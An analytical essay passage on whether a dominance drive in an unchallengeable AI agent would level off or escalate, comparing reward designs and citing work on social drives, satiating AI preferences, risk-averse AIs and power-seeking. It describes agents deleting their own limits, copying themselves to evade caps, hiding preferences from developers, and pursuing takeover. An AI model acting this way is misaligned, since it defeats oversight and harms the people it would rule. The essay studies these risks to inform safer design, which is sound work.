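A programmer could write that effect into the reward function, for instance by raising the bonus by 1% after each win. The agent's drive would then grow without limit, but only because the programmer had chosen a rule without a ceiling. A more informative experiment would keep the reward function fixed and look for growth that nobody had programmed. If the agent gave up more and more of its other rewards for the same act of submission, long after it had learned what that act was worth, something in the learning process would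 be steadily strengthening the drive.

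## Which model fits an unchallengeable artificial agent

How a dominance drive would change in an artificial agent that always wins depends on the agent's design. Steven Byrnes describes many of the design choices in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026). Programmers could put anything in the reward function of a brain-like AGI, which would then learn its desires from experience, as people do. Byrnes gives the example of a man whose friends admire wine connoisseurs and who comes to take pride in being one. Victories could change such learned desires but not the reward function, so the agent's drive for dominance should level off unless a programmer arranged otherwise.

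### Whether there is a dominance drive to copy

In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes traces much of human social life to one hypothetical brain circuit, the "compassion / spite circuit", which produces four kinds of reward.

| | What someone feels in general | What someone feels about you |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy Reward: their pleasure is rewarding | Approval Reward: their good opinion is rewarding |
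| Enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: their suffering is rewarding | Provocation Reward: picking fights with them is rewarding |

Approval Reward leads to status-seeking, as well as pride and a wish to follow social norms. In *Social status part 2/2* (2024), Byrnes doubts that people have an innate drive to lead others, because he thinks genes cannot plausibly specify anything so abstract. He suspects that people want to lead because of simpler drives, which he loosely describes as a drive to feel liked or admired and a drive to feel feared. The drive to feel feared is closest to the dominance drive, but he does not explain how it works in the brain.

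If Byrnes is right, programmers can't copy or omit the dominance drive as a unit. He recommends leaving out both rewards that involve enemies. He would keep Approval Reward, which he thinks gives rise to honesty and helpfulness, so the agent might still seek admiration. Even an agent with no social drive might rule people, since whoever leads also gets to satisfy their other desires.

In a discussion under *Social drives 2*, Byrnes suggests that when someone makes our life worse, the brain moves them from "friend" towards "enemy", and punishing them becomes rewarding. He says he has not worked out the mechanism. An agent with this kind of reward might lose interest in fighting once everyone obeyed it, because it would have few enemies, unless it came to treat even a slow answer as obstruction.

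### Brakes that a machine would lack

Animals and people have several brakes on dominance that software lacks by default. Programmers could imitate most of them, but a capable agent might remove the imitations. It would have much more reason to remove a brake that stopped it from getting something it still wanted than one that made it want less.

After a fight, an animal's hormones return to their usual level. A designer would have to build something similar into an artificial agent, such as a variable that rises with each win and then fades. An agent that could edit its own code might delete the variable to keep its drive for dominance. Deleting it would probably matter little, given how weakly testosterone predicts aggression in people.

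A designer would also have to build in fatigue. A computer needs electricity, but subduing one person does not leave it too tired to subdue the next. The designer could limit the agent to a few contests a day, but an agent that still wanted to fight would treat that limit as an obstacle and could get around it by making a copy of itself without the limit.

Even a winning animal can get hurt, which gives it a reason to avoid pointless fights. An unchallengeable agent would win unharmed, but its designer could discourage such fights by subtracting some reward for every contest, as Metoyer did for every use of the reset. The agent would then fight only when it expected to gain more than the penalty. If it could change its own reward function, though, it might switch off the penalty, as an injured athlete takes a painkiller to keep playing.

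Satiation is the most promising limit to build in, because a sated agent does not want more dominance and so has no obvious reason to raise its own target. If the agent could reset its need for dominance to zero, as Metoyer's agents did with their needs, it would not need anyone to dominate, but it would have a reason to stop people from removing its ability to reset.

Rivals restrain an agent from the outside. Designers could preserve this restraint by building several agents of similar strength, but an unchallengeable agent has by definition overcome all of them. It would also no longer risk being caught and shamed. Byrnes imagines a pessimist and an optimist arguing about how such power affects behavior. The pessimist thinks Approval Reward produces cooperation only among people of comparable power, and that people with unchecked power start to behave badly. The optimist cites Lee Kuan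 Yew, who had great power in Singapore for 30 years and, in the optimist's view, stayed fairly sane and humble. Byrnes concludes that some kinds of pride in behaving well could survive an extreme imbalance of power, but not automatically.

Software does not age, and its owner can restore it from a backup. A designer could give the agent an expiry date, but almost any lasting goal would give the agent a reason to cancel it. The lack of a natural lifespan may be the most important of the missing brakes, because it gives slow changes time to add up. A drive that grew by 1% a year would be 35% stronger after a 30-year reign. Without a limit, it would be about 21,000 times as strong after a thousand years.

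### The case for saturation

An agent that knew nobody could displace it would not need to dominate anyone for its own protection. If most of what looks like an appetite for dominance in dictators is fear, most of that appetite should disappear in such an agent. The drive would also stop growing once the agent fully predicted its victories, though it would not fade without a setpoint.

The agent might also run out of contests. If it were rewarded for winning rather than ruling, it would gain nothing once everyone had given way, and it might turn to other goals. Or it might create new contests by letting people rebel and then putting them down, much as some of Metoyer's agents dropped a key so they could pick it up again.

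### Preferences that are cheap to satisfy

A drive that never fades may still be harmless if a little is enough to satisfy it. In *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026), Redwood Research proposes that developers find out which of an AI system's unintended wants are easy to satisfy, and keep satisfying them unless they catch the system undermining their control. For example, developers could easily give a high score to a system that wanted one from its grader. Redwood Research compares such wants to hunger. Almost anyone would lie or steal if they could not eat otherwise, so stable societies let people get food honestly.

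Developers would look for a payment that the AI valued as highly as a 99% chance of getting the cheap thing it wanted most. If all its unintended wants were cheap to satisfy, the AI should then try to seize control only if it thought its chance of success was higher than 99% multiplied by its confidence that developers would pay. If it was 95% confident, that threshold would be about 94%.

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AI systems so that each extra dollar is worth less to them than the last. In its main example, the utility of w dollars is 1 − e^(−0.01w), which rises towards 1 but never reaches it. Such an AI would prefer a 51% chance of about $394 to a 50% chance of owning the universe, because $394 gives it 98% of the utility possible.

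Neither proposal can restrain an unchallengeable agent. An agent certain to succeed is above Redwood Research's threshold if it has any doubt about being paid. In Forethought's example, an agent 99% sure of payment has an expected utility below 0.99 however large the payment, while a successful takeover would give it almost 1. Both organizations accept that their methods would not work on extremely powerful systems, and hope to use them earlier, while a takeover attempt could still fail and leave the AI worse off.

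The formula also sets no point at which an agent already in charge would stop. Forethought points out that diminishing utility does not imply diminishing motivation. The curve describes which gambles the agent prefers, not how hard it will work for another dollar. If effort has no downside for the agent, it will always take the extra dollar. The same applies to a dominance drive with diminishing returns.

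Some dominance drives would be easy to satisfy, such as one that needed only ten people to give way or one that accepted simulated opponents. But if Russell was right that power lies in making people do what they would rather not, volunteers could not satisfy the drive, and the agent would have to coerce unwilling people. Simulated subjects might not solve the problem, because any detailed enough to suffer would be victims too. *Superintelligence 12*, a summary of part of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, uses the term "mind crime" for an AI's mistreatment of computations that matter morally.

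Developers might also never learn that the drive existed, because an AI could deny wanting something to keep their trust. When Redwood Research offered Claude Opus 4.6 a choice between payments, the model generally denied having preferences of its own. That could be true, but an AI hiding its preferences would say the same thing.

Satisfying an agent's other wants could make its drive for dominance more influential. Redwood Research imagines an AI whose motives are 90% easy to satisfy and 10% ambitious. Once developers satisfy the easy ones, the ambitious ones determine nearly everything it does. An unchallengeable agent could easily meet all its ordinary needs, so a dominance drive would have little competition from other motives. Training a satisfied AI to work harder might also unintentionally create a moving setpoint through what Redwood Research calls hedonic adaptation, in which small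 rewards no longer satisfy the AI.

### The case for escalation

Human rulers with a moving setpoint eventually run out of subjects, or of things those subjects can give. An artificial agent could find new areas of life to control, or create more minds to rule. It might also change what its subjects can give. Byrnes's pessimist expects a superintelligence that wanted admiration to brainwash people into adoring it, then alter their brains so they could feel more adoration than any human can now. An agent that wanted fear or obedience could increase people's capacity for those in the same way.

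The optimist replies that people do not only want to produce admiration in others. Some care how Jesus or a cartoon character would see them, and they can't win that approval by brainwashing the observer. Caring about such approval could restrain an agent that took pride in being honest or kind, but not one that took pride in being feared.

Copying could multiply an agent's demand for submission even if its setpoint never moved. Suppose an agent is content when 100 people submit to it, and it makes a million copies of itself. Together the copies need 100 million subjects if each counts only its own, but 100 are still enough if every copy counts a submission to any of them as its own. Forethought considers the same two possibilities for payments and recommends paying every copy, because developers may not know how much copies care about one another. If the agent instead had a drive to be first,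 its copies might fight, since only one can be first. They would be evenly matched, so each would again face rivals that could beat it.

People who submit could also strengthen the agent's desire for submission. To give an AGI something like Approval Reward, Byrnes would have people talk to it and react to what it did. After it took control, frightened people would praise whatever it did, and perhaps compete to praise it most. If it were still learning, it might learn that its harshest orders brought the warmest thanks. This is the most plausible way for an agent with a fixed reward function to behave as the ratchet model predicts, because the people under it would be raising the reward it received. Once their praise stopped rising, the learned desire should level off too.

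Designers could prevent this by freezing what the agent had learned before it gained power, but Byrnes thinks its old judgments of good and bad may then lose their meaning as its understanding of the world changes. Byrnes also sees a risk in letting the agent keep updating those judgments, because they can drift from what its designers intended as the world changes.

### The argument that security can never be complete

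Even an agent with a modest, fixed target might never stop. Bostrom imagines an AI whose only goal is to make ten paperclips. Once it seems to have made them, it can still gain a little by checking that there are ten, so stopping is never its best option. *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, extends the argument to protecting a result already achieved. An AI that wanted only to paint one car red could always become more certain that the car was red, and could build defenses to keep anyone from painting it blue.

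This is close to Hobbes's argument, except that it needs no actual enemy. Even an agent that nobody can displace could always assign some small probability to having a hidden rival or a faulty memory.

Suppose an agent wants only to stay first in rank for the next century. It values success at 1 and failure at 0, and thinks it has a 0.1% chance of failing. Each time it doubles its guards, it halves the remaining risk. The first doubling is worth 0.0005, the next 0.00025, and so on. All the doublings together are worth no more than 0.001, but each is worth something, so if guards cost nothing, the agent never stops adding them.

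Suppose each doubling uses resources worth 0.00001 in the same units. The sixth doubling is worth about 0.000016 and the seventh about 0.000008, so the agent stops after six, with 64 times as many guards as it started with. If the resources needed also double each time, as they would if every guard required the same amount, the agent stops after three doublings, with eight times as many guards.

Once costs are included, a bounded goal therefore doesn't justify unlimited effort, but this may not protect people much. If each doubling has a constant cost of 0.00000001, a thousandth of the first figure, the agent stops after 16 doublings, with about 65,000 times as many guards. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that free extra options can never lower the best result an agent could achieve, but that acquiring resources takes time and can provoke a response. Such a response would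 pose little threat to an agent nobody could defeat, so its costs might be very low.

What an agent gives up to stay dominant is a loss only if the agent values it. An agent whose only goal was to stay first would have no better use for its resources. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that real agents have several goals and will not pursue one at the expense of all the others. He says he could use more money but would not rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. He concludes that even if power is useful to an AI, it does not follow that the AI would seize enough of it to disempower humanity. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) formally supports the weaker claim that acquiring resources is useful for many different goals.

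Yudkowsky and Soares think that many goals make the problem worse, since one goal that is never satisfied is enough to use up everything left over. Whether they or Thorstad are right depends on the other goals. A wish to leave people free would limit expansion, unlike a wish for more computers. Thorstad's example is also less reassuring for an agent with a dominance drive. He refrains from robbing banks because he minds harming people, but such an agent might see subduing people as part of the benefit.

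Designers could also make the agent ignore tiny risks. If it treated any risk below 0.01% as zero, it would stop after doubling its guards four times, to 16 times the original number. But the period over which it measured risk would matter. An agent that ignored a 0.005% risk each day would accept a risk of 1.8% over a year and about 60% over 50 years. Ignoring such risks would be a poor way to stay in power, but people who hoped to be free one day might prefer it.

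The argument is also much weaker if the agent does not have to defend its gains. Elliott Thornley, who co-wrote *Risk-Averse AIs*, says that an agent can "bank" progress towards almost any goal. An AI that wants to create paperclips has banked each paperclip as soon as it exists, whatever happens to that paperclip later. By the same reasoning, an agent rewarded for each act of submission by others has banked every one it has received. High rank is harder to bank because it lasts only as long as others keep giving way.

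An agent rewarded for each act of submission by others has no need to defend past ones, but it has a reason to seek more forever. Rewarding it for holding a target rank instead would stop it from wanting more, but it would still have a position to guard. A designer could avoid both problems by rewarding only a limited number of acts by a fixed date. The agent could still check before the deadline that it had counted correctly, but nothing it did afterwards could improve the result.

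### Which designs lead to which outcome

| Design | Likely result once nobody can resist | What could upset it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed target rank, with a cost for effort | The drive goes quiet, and the agent keeps a limited guard | Very low costs, or separate targets for many copies |
| Fixed target rank, with no cost for effort and no tolerance for risk | The agent wants no higher rank but keeps expanding its defenses | A rule to ignore small risks |
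| Fixed reward for every act of submission | The drive levels off, but the agent keeps subduing people | A limit on how many acts count |
| Diminishing reward for submission | The agent turns to other goals when they offer more | No other goals, or goals that are already satisfied |
| Target that rises with success | Demands grow while the agent can find more to demand | Larger demands that cost too much |
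| Reward that programmers make grow with every win | The drive itself grows | A ceiling on the reward |

The drive for dominance can grow without limit only if the reward function contains a special rule or the prediction error never disappears. For the drive to switch off, designers would have to give it a target. Without any of these conditions, the drive will most likely level off and stay active, though the agent's demands may still grow as it discovers new ways to satisfy the drive. For the people it rules, this could be nearly as bad as a drive that grows without limit.

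The safest choice would be to leave out the rewards that produce the drive. If some of the drive developed anyway, a fixed target would be better than a reward for every victory. *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* describes the SatisfIA project, which develops agents that meet set requirements instead of maximizing a quantity. Such an agent would stop at its target only if it were not also required to make failure as unlikely as possible.

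Developers would have to test any of these designs while they could still defeat the agent. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) studied a similar problem in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*. Developers can feasibly train AI systems to avoid risk only with small gambles. According to Forethought, the caution that models learned at low stakes carried over substantially, but imperfectly, to astronomically high ones. Those high stakes were presumably hypothetical, since nobody can safely offer a model a real chance to take over the world. An agent whose dominance drive stopped at its target in every test might therefore still behave differently once it knew that nobody could defeat it.
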